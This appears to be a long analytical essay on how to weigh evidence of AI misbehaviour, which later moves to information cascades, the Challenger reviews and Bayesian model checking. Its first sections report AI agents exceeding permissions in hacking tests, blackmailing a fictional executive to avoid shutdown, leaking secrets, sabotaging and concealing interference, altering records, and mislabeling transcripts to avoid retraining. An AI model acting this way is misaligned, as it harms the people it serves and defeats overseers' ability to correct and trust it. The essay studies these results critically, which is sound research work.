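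A setup error comes closest to a full explanation in the website case. The fictional target shared its name with a real site, the model believed it had no internet access, and, according to OpenAI, it mistook the site for part of the exercise. OpenAI may be right, but Anthropic had said much the same about its own models before it ran the experiments, so OpenAI's explanation needs similar tests.

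AISI's open access and the defeat of OpenAI's isolation need separate explanations, unless something else connects all the cases. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports two suggestions. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, points to the assignment: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thinks that talk of AI "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the incidents possible. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, which studies scheming by AI systems, points to the models. Models from several developers behaved similarly even though the developers had strong financial reasons to prevent it, which suggests to him that the problem is hard to remove.

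Either suggestion could explain every incident by one lasting cause, but they imply different behavior in ordinary work. If the hacking assignment is responsible, agents with other tasks should mostly stay within their limits. OpenAI found exceptions in its training records. One agent had to set a particular time on a social media post. Its tools did not allow this, so it took administrator control of its computer to make the change. Training had rewarded such conduct, and it became more common.

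Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million records, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity, and found nothing else as severe as the four known incidents. The tendency to exceed limits isn't confined to hacking tests, but all the serious attacks that Anthropic found came from them. Anthropic thinks such conduct is unlikely in ordinary use. However, it had not learned from its pre-release testing that misconduct this severe was possible, because the tests had never included a hacking exercise that gave mixed signs about whether it was real and had no solution within its limits.

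## How much should an artificial test setup discount a finding?

Most evidence about AI misbehavior comes from situations that researchers made up, though in the escapes of 2026 the agents reached the systems of real organizations. When a model misbehaves in a fictional office, anyone who already thinks it is safe can reply that the setup was artificial. This is another side explanation, and it is often true. The finding should then count for less, but someone has to decide how much less.

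### Blackmail at a fictional company

Anthropic published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2025. A model acted as an assistant that could read a fictional company's email and send messages without approval. The emails showed that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. In many runs, the model threatened, without being told to, to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the shutdown.

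Anthropic tested 16 models from several developers, with 100 runs per model in each condition. It varied two possible motives, the threat of replacement and a conflict between the goal Anthropic had given the model, usually to serve American interests, and the new direction of the company in the scenario. In a second scenario, a supposed competitor asked the model for secret defense blueprints.

| Model | Blackmail, with threat and goal conflict | Blackmail, with threat only | Leaking, with goal conflict only |
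|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | 0% | 99% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 0% | 44% |

When Anthropic removed both motives, the only misbehavior was a single leak by Llama 4 Maverick. The motives therefore caused the misbehavior, at least in these scenarios. But the rates varied so much between conditions that no single rate describes how a model behaves. Headlines still used the highest rate, as in Nolan's *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (2025).

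Wording also affected the results. When Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 not to use people's private affairs as leverage, its blackmail rate fell from 96% to 37%. Telling it not to disclose confidential information lowered its leak rate only from 96% to 75%. In another test, Anthropic gave it eight different goals that conflicted with those of the company in the scenario, and the share of runs with a leak ranged from 2% to 84%.

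Anthropic disclosed that its researchers had repeatedly revised the study's prompts to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave. They had also closed off the honest alternatives, so that a model had to choose between doing harm and failing at its goal. Anthropic also acknowledged that the important facts were close together, which may have encouraged the models to use all of them. It knew of no similar case in real use.

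### The search for failures in 2026

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) reported four new scenarios with newer models. In three of them, an automated auditor played the people around the model, and the researchers ran each model 20 times.

The first scenario took place in a fictional AI laboratory, where the model had objected to an experiment that its team then approved. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6 concealed its interference once. The other ten models all interfered openly in some runs but never concealed it.

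In another scenario, a company founder wanted to keep investors from learning about a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records for him in all 20 runs and Grok 4.3 in 19, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. Leaks were much rarer in a scenario where managers ignored a genuine safety concern. Claude Opus 4.7 sent confidential information outside the company in three runs, six models did so once, and six never did. In one earlier run, however, Claude Opus 4.5 gave a hesitant employee evidence and helped her word a disclosure.

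The fourth scenario was a simpler experiment in which models had to label transcripts of another model refusing an order on ethical grounds. Under the instructions, the right label was always "non-compliant." The researchers varied one sentence about what would happen to the labeled transcripts. When it said that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train such behavior away, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 attempts. The error rate was 16.7% when the other label carried the penalty and 27.8% when the sentence was missing. Nothing else changed, so the difference must come from the stated consequence.

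Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. They were looking for failures, and they tailored each scenario to the models they were working with at the time. A model may have a low rate only because nobody looked for its particular weakness. Twenty runs is also a small sample. By their statistical method, a model that misbehaves in none of them could still have a true rate of up to about 16%.

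### The critics

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan, and many people took this as evidence of real language. The psychologist Herb Terrace later recorded every exchange between another chimpanzee, Nim, and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see.

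The critics, who work at AISI, find similar faults in the AI research. They say it relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describes models as if they had human intentions. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 tricked a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and done the browsing for the model.

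Summerfield and colleagues also think that a frightening story can make an ordinary result look sinister. If researchers tell a model to finish a task no matter what and also to shut itself down, it may waver between the two. It might waver in the same way if they told it to recommend one dessert and then said another was better, but nobody would call that dangerous. They say that the blackmail scenario put strong pressure on the model and left it no other way to meet its goal, so the result is weak evidence of how often models would resort to blackmail in the real world.

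Some of these criticisms fit the 2025 study better than others. It reported rates over many runs instead of anecdotes, and it had control conditions. But those controls removed the model's motives without adding alternatives, so they can't show how much of the blackmail depended on having no honest way out. The comparison with an actor is less reassuring for an agent that can send email, because a threat sent in character still reaches a real person.

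David Sacks, co-chair of the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, attacked the study more bluntly in April 2026. According to Fox Business' *Expert rips ‘irresponsible’ AI study over blackmail scenarios*, he said the researchers had needed more than 200 versions of the prompt to get a "headline-grabbing result." He argued that the model was following instructions, not scheming, and that nobody had seen such behavior outside tests in the year since.

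Anthropic itself acknowledged revising the prompts and closing off the alternatives. But following instructions can't fully explain the blackmail, since Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 86% of runs when it had no assigned goal, and in 37% when it had orders not to. The scarcity of real cases is fair evidence that such behavior is rare in ordinary use, but Lynch and colleagues describe one in which a volunteer rejected an autonomous agent's contribution to a software project, and the agent published a personal attack to pressure him into changing his mind.

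An online critic also complains that the blackmail study has no clear threat model. A threat model would describe a real situation that could arise and explain why the AI model would receive similar input, respond as it did in the test, and cause harm by doing so. The original scenario was so strange that the critic could not tell what real situation it stood for.

The critic then rewrote the scenario as a routine business decision to switch from Claude Opus 4 to another company's model. In 30 runs, Claude attempted blackmail only once, but it often told other employees about the affair, and it accepted the switch without resistance only about half the time. The critic found this more alarming than Anthropic's results. But the prompt kept a clause from the original that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to keep pursuing its goals. When the critic removed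 that clause from one version, the model showed no signs of self-preservation in ten runs. Removing it from Anthropic's original scenario did not stop the blackmail.

### The case for contrived tests

Evan Hubinger, a researcher on the 2025 study, agreed that the scenarios were unrealistic in many ways. They were meant to prove that a model could do something as bad as blackmail without being told to. Anthropic had trained its models not to behave like this even in unrealistic situations, so the result showed a failure of that training. Hubinger accepted that a model may just be continuing what looks like a fictional story, but he did not think this excused the behavior, because developers don't want a model that blackmails people whenever its situation resembles fiction.

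Hubinger described the work as an early step in a search for the most realistic scenario in which models still misbehave. Researchers already have highly fictional scenarios that produce misbehavior and realistic ones that don't, so they try cases in between.

Others defend contrived tests as a way to map what a model can be led to do. Researchers try many framings and record which actions follow and how often. A prompt that took hundreds of attempts is then less of a problem, because the effort needed is also useful information. AISI already measures safeguards this way, by timing how long its testers take to get around them.

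These arguments support a limited claim. If a model blackmails someone in a contrived test, it can be led to blackmail, and the artificial setup is no reason to doubt that. But the setup matters a great deal when people use the same result to predict what the model will do in real use.

### Models that suspect a test

Artificial tests can hide danger, though people usually worry that they exaggerate it. In one version of the blackmail scenario, Anthropic told Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. It classified the situation as real in 21.4% of 500 runs and as an evaluation in 64.8%. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs it classified as real and 6.5% of those it classified as an evaluation.

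If these statements reflected how the model interpreted its situation, a more realistic test might have produced more blackmail. But Anthropic cautions that a model's written reasoning may not match the process that produces its actions. Something else in a run could have led the model both to call the situation real and to send the threat. Lynch and colleagues cite stronger evidence from an experiment that changed the model directly. When researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal representations of being in an evaluation, its blackmail rate in the original scenario rose from 0% to about 7%.

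Suspicion of being tested might also make misbehavior more likely. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (Baek, Li and colleagues, 2026) suggests that models may misbehave in response to what safety researchers seem to want to see. Models told that they were in real use still classified 15% to 55% of conversations as evaluations. A model hiding bad goals should behave well whenever it suspects a test, so misbehavior by a suspicious model needs another explanation. Baek and colleagues admit that this argument has a gap, because a scheming model might not trust its own suspicion.

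Claude Opus 4 doesn't fit their explanation, since it behaved much better when it called the situation an evaluation, but Gemini 3.1 Pro might. In the laboratory scenario, Gemini mentioned a possible evaluation and concealed its interference more often than any other model. It mentioned an evaluation in 12 of its 20 runs, and it concealed its interference in seven of those 12 and four of the other eight. These numbers are too small to show whether suspicion made a difference.

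### Calculating the discount

A test setup is representative if behavior in it is a good guide to behavior in real use. In *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026) examine tests that briefly describe a situation to a model and ask what it would do. Applying the results to real use assumes that the model's answer carries over to an agent with tools, and that behavior in one situation carries over to others. Both assumptions may be wrong. For example, a test might state plainly that the company will retire the model tomorrow, while a real agent might find that fact in a long email, among lunch plans and a fire safety policy. Conclusions from the blackmail scenario depend less on the first assumption, because the model took simulated actions, but they still depend on the second.

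Suppose a setup has a 20% chance of being representative. If it is, a dangerous model misbehaves with probability 0.8 and a safe one with probability 0.1. If it isn't, both misbehave with probability 0.8, because the setup would push almost any model into it. The likelihood ratio of a positive result, meaning one in which the model misbehaves, is then

0.8 / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.8) = 0.8 / 0.66 = 1.21.

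Someone who initially gave a 10% chance that the model was dangerous should raise it to about 12%. If the setup were known to be representative, the likelihood ratio would be 8 and the chance would rise to 47%. The artificial setup therefore removes most, but not all, of the finding's weight.

The evidence left after discounting can add up across studies, but how much depends on whether they share a flaw. If five studies with positive results have unrelated flaws, their likelihood ratios of 1.21 each multiply to 1.21⁵, or about 2.6. If a single flaw affects all five or none, the combined ratio is only 1.25, because there is an 80% chance that even a safe model would misbehave as often as a dangerous one in every study.

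| Chance that a setup is representative | One positive result | Five, with independent flaws | Five, sharing one flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.21 | 2.6 | 1.25 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 4.7 | About 2,300 | 10 |

A skeptic who treats each weak result as no evidence ends up with a ratio of 1 after five independent studies, when it should be 2.6, and still has 1 after twenty, when it should be about 47. An alarmed reader who makes the opposite mistake, treating five studies with the same flaw as independent, gets 2.6 when the right figure is 1.25. This second mistake is also easy to make within a single study. A hundred runs of one scenario measure precisely how a model behaves in that scenario, but they share all its flaws and can't raise the ratio above 1.25.

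Real studies usually fall in between. The 2025 and 2026 experiments used different stories, but both put models in fictional workplaces and looked for prompts that produced failures. If Baek and colleagues are right, many studies by safety researchers also share another flaw, which is that models respond to what the researchers seem to want. Someone who thinks the five studies are equally likely to have one shared flaw or five independent ones should use a ratio of about 1.7.

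On these numbers, good behavior is stronger evidence about a model's safety than misbehavior is. A safe model behaves well 34% of the time and a dangerous one 20%, so good behavior favors safety by 1.7 to 1. If both kinds of model recognized the test half the time and always behaved well when they did, that ratio would fall to 1.1 to 1.

### Finding out whether a setup is representative

The 20% is an assumption that better studies could replace with evidence. Researchers can start by removing parts of a scenario to see which ones cause the misbehavior. *AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) did this with 35 workplace scenarios in seven industries. It tested ten models 25 times in each scenario, without the time pressure of the blackmail study, and let them discover the threat and the opportunity for misconduct during routine tasks. It then removed the threat, the opportunity, or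 both.

| Model | Threat and opportunity | Threat only | Opportunity only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.1% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 0.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 36.3% | 9.5% | 31.2% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 18.5% | 5.0% | 20.2% | 0.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

These results count against part of the critics' case. GPT-5.4 nano misbehaved about as often without any threat, so a dramatic story about its survival can't explain its conduct. The scenarios also didn't push every model into misconduct, unlike the unrepresentative setup in the calculation. Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always behaved well, though possibly because it recognized the tests. Zhang and colleagues tried to make recognition less likely, but their results can't show how often real work offers similar opportunities for misconduct.

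The dessert example suggests that researchers could also run a control that keeps the conflict between two instructions but replaces the menacing story with a harmless one. If a model wavers equally often in both, what looked like a wish to survive was an ordinary difficulty with conflicting instructions. Researchers can also change one sentence at a time, as in the labeling experiment, to see what a model is responding to.

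Lynch and colleagues want researchers to create fixed, shared scenarios that don't favor any one developer's models. This would make rates comparable between models and remove the bias that comes from tailoring scenarios to a few of them. But any flaw in the scenarios would then affect every study that used them. Critics and defenders could reduce that risk by designing the scenarios together and agreeing beforehand on which results would count against each side. Summerfield and colleagues recommend this kind of adversarial collaboration, and also recommend registering plans in advance.

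The most direct check is to predict behavior in real use and then see whether the prediction comes true. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes an attempt to forecast how often models in OpenAI's GPT-5 series would misbehave after release, using ChatGPT traffic with identifying details removed. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made their predictions without knowing the outcomes.

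A successful forecast can strengthen a finding more than many repeated studies. Suppose a representative setup gives an accurate forecast 90% of the time and an unrepresentative one does so 20% of the time. One accurate forecast would raise the chance that the setup is representative from 20% to 53%. A single positive result would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.9, while no number of studies sharing an unchecked flaw could raise the ratio above 1.25.

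But forecasts that are accurate for common, minor misbehavior may not hold for rare, serious misbehavior, especially if the danger begins only past some threshold. They also apply only to the kind of use the researchers sampled. The ChatGPT traffic did not include business accounts, use through OpenAI's programming interface, or its coding agent Codex, so it left out many of the settings in which a model might read a company's email and act on it.

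## How can many rational people settle on the same error?

Five studies that share a flaw provide little more evidence than one, and the same is true of opinions. If seven managers approve a launch, and six do so mainly because the first did, their approvals provide about as much information as one.

Economists have shown that even people who reason perfectly can settle on the same error. Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, imagines 100 people choosing in turn between two neighboring restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking that A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Each also has an equally reliable private tip. Ninety-nine tips favor B, but the one person whose tip favors A happens to choose first and goes to A.

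The second person can work out that the first had a tip for A. That tip cancels her own tip for B, which leaves only the 51%, so she also goes to A. She would have gone there whatever her tip was, so the third person learns nothing from her choice and faces the same decision she did. All 100 people end up at A, although their combined tips make it practically certain that B is better.

The second person made the best choice for herself. But if she had followed her own tip, the third person would have known about it and chosen B, and so would everyone after that. Banerjee calls this harm to other people a herd externality.

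### When a cascade starts

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) independently studied the same problem in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*. In an informational cascade, people rationally follow earlier choices and ignore their own private evidence. Suppose two options are equally likely to be better, and each person has a private signal that is right two thirds of the time. People choose in turn, seeing the earlier choices but not the signals behind them. Anyone who is undecided follows their own signal.

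The first person follows their own signal. The second does too, because even if the two signals conflict, the evidence is balanced. The third person can therefore infer both signals from the first two choices. If those choices agree, the odds are 4 to 1 that they are right. A contrary signal would only reduce the odds to 2 to 1, so the third person makes the same choice whatever their own signal is. The fourth learns nothing from the third's choice and also goes along. If the first two choices disagree, they cancel out, and the third person is in the same position as the first.

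A cascade thus begins as soon as the evidence leans two signals one way. Two signals are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9, so a cascade is four times as likely to be right as wrong. It is wrong 20% of the time, however many people join. (Bikhchandani and colleagues have undecided people toss a coin. This makes their choices less revealing and raises the figure to 29%.)

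| Number of people | Chance that the last one errs, seeing earlier choices | Chance that a majority of all their signals errs |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 26% | 26% |
| 5 | 23% | 21% |
| 11 | 20% | 12% |
| 21 | 20% | 5.6% |
| 51 | 20% | 0.7% |

Someone at the end of a line of 51 people is about as reliable as a majority vote of five people, because nobody can see the other signals.

Following others is still sensible for each person, who would be wrong 33% of the time if they chose alone. But it doesn't justify great confidence, because a thousand identical choices may rest on two signals. A person who understands this keeps the odds that the shared choice is right at 4 to 1.

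A group can become less reliable when the first person to decide is better informed than the rest. Suppose the first person's signal is right 75% of the time and everyone else's is still right two thirds of the time. Everyone after the first person now defers to them, so the whole group is wrong 25% of the time instead of 20%. Bikhchandani and colleagues suggest that it may be better for the least informed people to decide first, though they find it hard to see how such an order would arise by itself.

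### Cascades in the laboratory

Anderson and Holt (1997), in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory*, tested the model with two urns. One held two light balls and one dark, and the other held two dark and one light. The experimenters picked an urn at random without revealing which. Six participants took turns drawing a ball in private, putting it back, and publicly guessing the urn. A single draw indicated the right urn two thirds of the time, and participants earned money only for a correct guess.

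Cascades formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which the early guesses leaned far enough one way to start one. Some settled on the wrong answer because the first draws were misleading. The participants may not have been using Bayes' rule, since counting the earlier guesses and adding their own draw would usually have given the same answer as the rule.

Later work found that people follow others less than the theory predicts. Weizsäcker (2010), in *Do We Follow Others When We Should?*, combined 13 experiments and found that people usually stuck with their own signal when they should have gone against it. On average, they went against it only when the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, though anything above even odds should have been enough. In the two-thirds example, the third person faces odds of exactly 2 to 1 after seeing two choices against their signal, so many people would hesitate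 to follow the others.

Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on that work, found a smaller bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the signals from the experimental results, although the participants had been told the true figures. Using the true figures and 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, the comment found that people followed others 60% of the time when they should have, compared with Weizsäcker's 44%. When people should have followed their own signal, they did so 92% of the time.

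This bias partly protects groups from cascades. People who trust their own signals too much make slightly worse choices, but those choices reveal more about their signals to the people who choose next.

### Why a cascade breaks easily

A cascade can involve millions of people and still collapse when a little public evidence arrives. In the two-thirds example, suppose everyone learns of one contrary finding that is as reliable as a single private signal. The lead falls from two signals to one. The next person with a contrary signal now has evenly balanced evidence and follows their own signal, so choices start to carry information again.

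Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much a few such public findings help when signals are right 75% of the time. With none, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81% of the time. An average of one per thousand people raises this to 86%, and an average of ten raises it to 98%.

They give a possible example from a village in New Mexico, where 84 growers could plant a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share who planted it rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949 because the villagers had decided that the new corn tasted worse.

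In conformity, unlike in a cascade, people may copy others because they dislike standing out or because the group punishes anyone who does. Bikhchandani and colleagues point out that these pressures grow stronger as more people join, whereas a cascade does not. Banerjee also distinguishes his model from an earlier one in which managers imitate one another to persuade their employers that they are competent. The diners in his model only want a good meal and gain nothing by looking right.

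These causes are hard to tell apart by watching people agree. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, repeated the urn experiment and added a version that rewarded people for making the same report as others. A group in either version can end up unanimous. But a secret ballot should change the answers of people who fear for their reputations and not those of people in a cascade, who think the group is probably right. People in a cascade also have no reason to hide their private evidence if someone asks for it.

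### Counting the same evidence many times

An error becomes much harder to correct if people forget that others have been imitating too. Eyster and Rabin (2010) studied people who assume that each earlier choice reflects only the chooser's private evidence. When 100 diners in a row choose restaurant A, a fully rational observer infers two signals in its favor, while a naive observer infers 100.

Suppose that twenty people in the two-thirds example have all made the same choice. The rational odds are still 4 to 1, and two contrary public findings would make them even. The naive odds are about a million to 1, and twenty such findings would be needed to make them even.

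Eyster and Rabin show that overcounting can mislead people even when everyone announces an exact probability, a setting in which rational people would not get stuck. The second person correctly combines the first signal with their own. The third person adds up both announcements and so counts the first signal twice. The fourth counts it four times, and the tenth 256 times. In simulations, about 11% of groups that overcounted this way became certain of the wrong answer.

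Rational people can't often be both confident and wrong. A rational person who starts with even odds has at most about a 1% chance of becoming at least 99% sure of a falsehood. That limit assumes that the person's model is right. Eyster and Rabin attribute overcounting to inattention, but correct updating under a wrong model in which nobody learns from anybody else would produce the same beliefs.

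Eyster and Rabin argue that the damage comes mostly from giving early signals too much weight compared with later ones. This can be consistent with the laboratory finding that people give others too little weight, because a person can underrate the group as a whole and still count its first member many times over. Gagnon-Bartsch and Rabin (2022) add that it seems unrealistic to expect people to discount all the repetition when every neighbor has picked the same stock or drug.

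### NASA's review as a chain of inference

NASA's Flight Readiness Review looked like a cascade. An exhibit shown to the presidential commission chaired by William Rogers lists seven levels of review for Challenger's boosters, from the contractor's own board to one at headquarters. A final check followed the day before launch. According to the exhibit, nobody raised any concern about O-ring erosion during the process.

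Because of what Vaughan calls structural secrecy, the higher boards depended on the lower ones for analysis. They resembled people in Banerjee's fuller model who have no tip of their own and can only copy someone else. If seven boards judged independently and each was right two thirds of the time, a majority would be wrong 17% of the time. If six copied the first, all seven would be wrong 33% of the time.

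Thiokol's engineers, the best-informed group, also gave their approval first. A headquarters official had good reason to think that they understood the joint better than he did. Deferring to them was reasonable, but it meant that his approval added little to theirs.

The model fits badly in other respects. People in the model see only one another's choices, but NASA's engineers shared test results, argued about them and met repeatedly. Vaughan calls the review adversarial and open to all, and says everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem. The Rogers Commission found that senior officials routinely encouraged people to report new concerns between the review and the meeting on the day before launch. When people can see the evidence behind earlier choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence should change what they do. The silence at the end of the final teleconference wasn't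 a cascade either, because Boisjoly and Thompson still believed the evidence they had presented.

NASA's reviewers had much of their evidence in common. Pooling eleven signals works because their errors are independent, but the reviewers relied on the same recovered boosters and the same calculation of maximum erosion. Nobody had compared temperature with damage, so there was no such comparison for a more open meeting to bring out.

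A simple cascade also doesn't explain why the belief that the joint was safe lasted so long. In August 1985, headquarters heard about every known case of damage, but the flights continued. One reason may be that the evidence came with reassurance. The Commission found that NASA had minimized the joint's problems in management briefings, and the cascade models don't include anyone who plays down evidence.

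Overcounting could also have made the belief last. In February 1985, the chart for headquarters cited the March 1984 review as support for accepting the new damage. Anyone who took that earlier approval as a separate opinion was counting the same analysis twice. But the citation doesn't show how much weight the officials gave the review, and they also had new safe flights to consider.

### Passing on evidence instead of verdicts

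Banerjee's remedy is to stop the first few people from seeing what the others choose. If eleven people in the two-thirds example chose independently and then revealed their choices, everyone after them could follow the majority and be wrong about 12% of the time instead of 20%. The drawback is that the first eleven diners would each have a one in three chance of a bad meal. A launch review can avoid most of this drawback because nobody acts on a single reviewer's opinion. Reviewers can write down their first judgments separately, then discuss them before anyone decides.

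Reviewers should record how confident they are as well as how they vote. A reviewer who is 51% sure that a launch is safe enough and one who is 99% sure may both vote to go, and the next board can't tell the two votes apart. Banerjee notes that herding disappears in models where people's choices reveal all their information, for example when each person gives a best estimate of some quantity. But precise estimates didn't prevent overcounting in Eyster and Rabin's model, so each reviewer should also state which tests and earlier opinions the estimate relies on. The next board could then see whether three favorable judgments came from one calculation.

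After Challenger, NASA let engineers take part in reviews at every level, rather than only the lower ones. Senior managers could then hear the evidence directly from the people who understood it. Foam strikes still came to seem harmless before the loss of Columbia. Engineers who share a mistaken explanation can repeat it at every review.

An independent judgment is most useful when it starts from different data or a different method. A second team that received only the 0.090-inch limit for O-ring erosion could have checked the arithmetic and agreed. A team that started with the recovered rings and the weather records would have had a better chance of asking whether cold mattered. Such a review takes time and duplicates work, so it makes the most sense when many approvals of a dangerous decision all rely on one analysis.

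## How can an observer allow for a wrong model?

Independent reviewers can still all be wrong if none of them has thought of the right explanation. People who suspect their list of explanations is incomplete can reserve some belief for "something else" or test how well the listed explanations fit the data. They can also choose actions that would have tolerable results even if every explanation on the list were wrong.

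### Reserving belief for "something else"

An observer can allow for a wrong model by giving some probability to a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the explicitly stated ones is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony proposed this in 1970 as a way to keep an open mind, but he advised against giving the catch-all a definite number (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016, *New Theory about Old Evidence*). John Earman, another philosopher, later described the catch-all as a well of probability, from which a new theory draws its starting probability while the older theories keep theirs.

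A catch-all hypothesis is hard to update because Bayes' rule requires the probability of the evidence under each hypothesis, and "something else is true" doesn't imply any particular probability. Suppose the safety officer gives the catch-all 10% and splits the other 90% equally between constant accident rates of 1% and 10% per release. Twenty releases then go by without an accident. If the unknown truth made that record certain, belief in the catch-all should rise to 19%. If it made the record almost impossible, belief in the catch-all should fall almost to zero. The officer has no basis for choosing any particular figure in that range.

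The estimate for the next release, the twenty-first, is even vaguer. If belief in the catch-all has risen to 19%, the chance of an accident could be anywhere from 1.8% to 21%, depending on how likely an accident is if the catch-all is true. The officer has allowed for a wrong model but can't say whether the release is safe.

Gelman and Shalizi (2010) argue in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* that including a "none of the above" option would generally have large effects on the other conclusions, even if someone could calculate how probable that option made the data.

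### Carving out a new hypothesis

Wenmackers and Romeijn accept that the catch-all has no definite probability. In their open-minded Bayesianism, an observer's beliefs about the listed hypotheses apply only if one of those hypotheses is true. The observer follows Bayes' rule until someone thinks of a new hypothesis, and then follows a second rule.

Under that rule, the new hypothesis takes over part of the catch-all's unknown probability. The observer gives it a prior retroactively, works out how well it would have predicted the evidence already collected, and calculates how much belief it deserves now. The old hypotheses shrink to make room, but the ratios between them stay the same:

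new belief in an old hypothesis = (1 − belief in the new hypothesis) × its previous belief.

Wenmackers and Romeijn give the example of a food inspector who tests a restaurant's dishes for *Salmonella*. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes proper precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't. All five dishes she tests are positive. She then realizes that her test strips may be contaminated, which would make every test positive. In the figures below, she starts by considering the available hypotheses equally likely.

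| Hypothesis | Chance of five positives | Belief before she suspects the strips | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful kitchen | 1 in 10 billion | 0.00003% | About 1 in 10 billion |
| Careless kitchen | 1 in 3,125 | 99.99997% | 0.03% |
| Contaminated strips | 100% | – | 99.97% |

She had been almost certain that the kitchen was careless, and she has seen no new evidence since. The five positives still favor a careless kitchen over a careful one by 3.2 million to 1, but they favor contaminated strips far more strongly.

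The safety officer could use the same method. If the officer first thinks of the delayed hazard after twenty quiet releases and gives it a retroactive prior of 5%, its probability should now be about 10%, which is the figure reached by the colleague who had considered the hazard from the beginning.

A weakness of this method is that observers choose the new hypothesis and its prior after seeing the data, so they can invent something that fits perfectly. A cook who infects every dish would explain the five positives as well as contaminated strips would. To tell these explanations apart, the inspector needs new evidence, such as a strip's result on something she knows is clean. *On the Truth-Convergence of Open-Minded Bayesianism* (2021) shows that the method also loses the usual guarantee that belief will converge on the true hypothesis. An endless supply of false hypotheses, each tailored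 to the data so far, could keep the observer from settling on the true one. The paper offers a modified method that preserves a version of the guarantee.

Wenmackers and Romeijn give no rule for when to look for a new hypothesis, but they note that people typically look for one when the evidence is very improbable under every hypothesis they have, as the five positives were. To notice this, the observer has to compare each hypothesis with the data as well as with the other hypotheses.

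### Checking a model against the data

Statisticians call this model checking. Gelman and Shalizi, building on work by George Box (1980) and others, explain why Bayesians need it. A Bayesian calculation proceeds as if one of the listed hypotheses were exactly true, but the scientist running it usually knows that none is. The scientist therefore has to look for the errors from outside the calculation. One method is a posterior predictive check, which has four steps.

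1. Fit the model to the data.
2. Use the fitted model to simulate many data sets of the same size and shape as the real one.
3. Choose a feature of the data that would probably look different if the model were wrong in a way that matters, and measure it in the real and simulated data.
4. Count how often the simulated data are at least as extreme as the real data. If this is rare, the model is probably missing something.

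Gelman and his colleagues used such comparisons to study how income affects voting in American states. Their first model assumed that income had the same effect everywhere, but graphs showed that the model fitted the survey data badly. When they let the effect vary, they found a much wider gap between rich and poor voters in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true.

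People can reject a model this way before they have a better one. By 1900, physicists had enough unexplained results to know that Newtonian physics had serious problems, though they did not yet have relativity or quantum mechanics.

Passing a check means little unless a wrong model would probably have failed it. Gelman and Shalizi take this idea, called severity, from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. Suppose engineers assume every shuttle flight has the same chance of O-ring damage and estimate that chance from a record of seven damaged flights out of 23. Records simulated from this model will also average about seven damaged flights, so the model would almost certainly pass a check on the total, even if cold makes damage more likely. To find out whether cold matters, the engineers have to check whether damage was more common on colder flights.

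### The O-ring temperature record

On the night before Challenger's launch, managers compared damage with temperature, but only for the flights that had damage, according to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. The seven flights with damaged field joints had launched with O-ring temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. The coldest and warmest of these had more damage than the ones in between, so a graph of them was U-shaped and showed no sign that cold caused the damage.

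Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley (1989) report in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* that people left out the undamaged flights because they thought those flights contributed no information about temperature. But without those flights, nobody could see how often a warm launch had gone well.

| O-ring temperature | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F | 4 | 4 |
| 66–69°F | 6 | 0 |
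| 70–75°F | 8 | 3 |
| 76–81°F | 5 | 0 |

The Commission counted damage on all four flights at 63°F or below and on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. The table's warmer group has only 19 flights because NASA lost the fourth mission's boosters at sea and could not inspect them.

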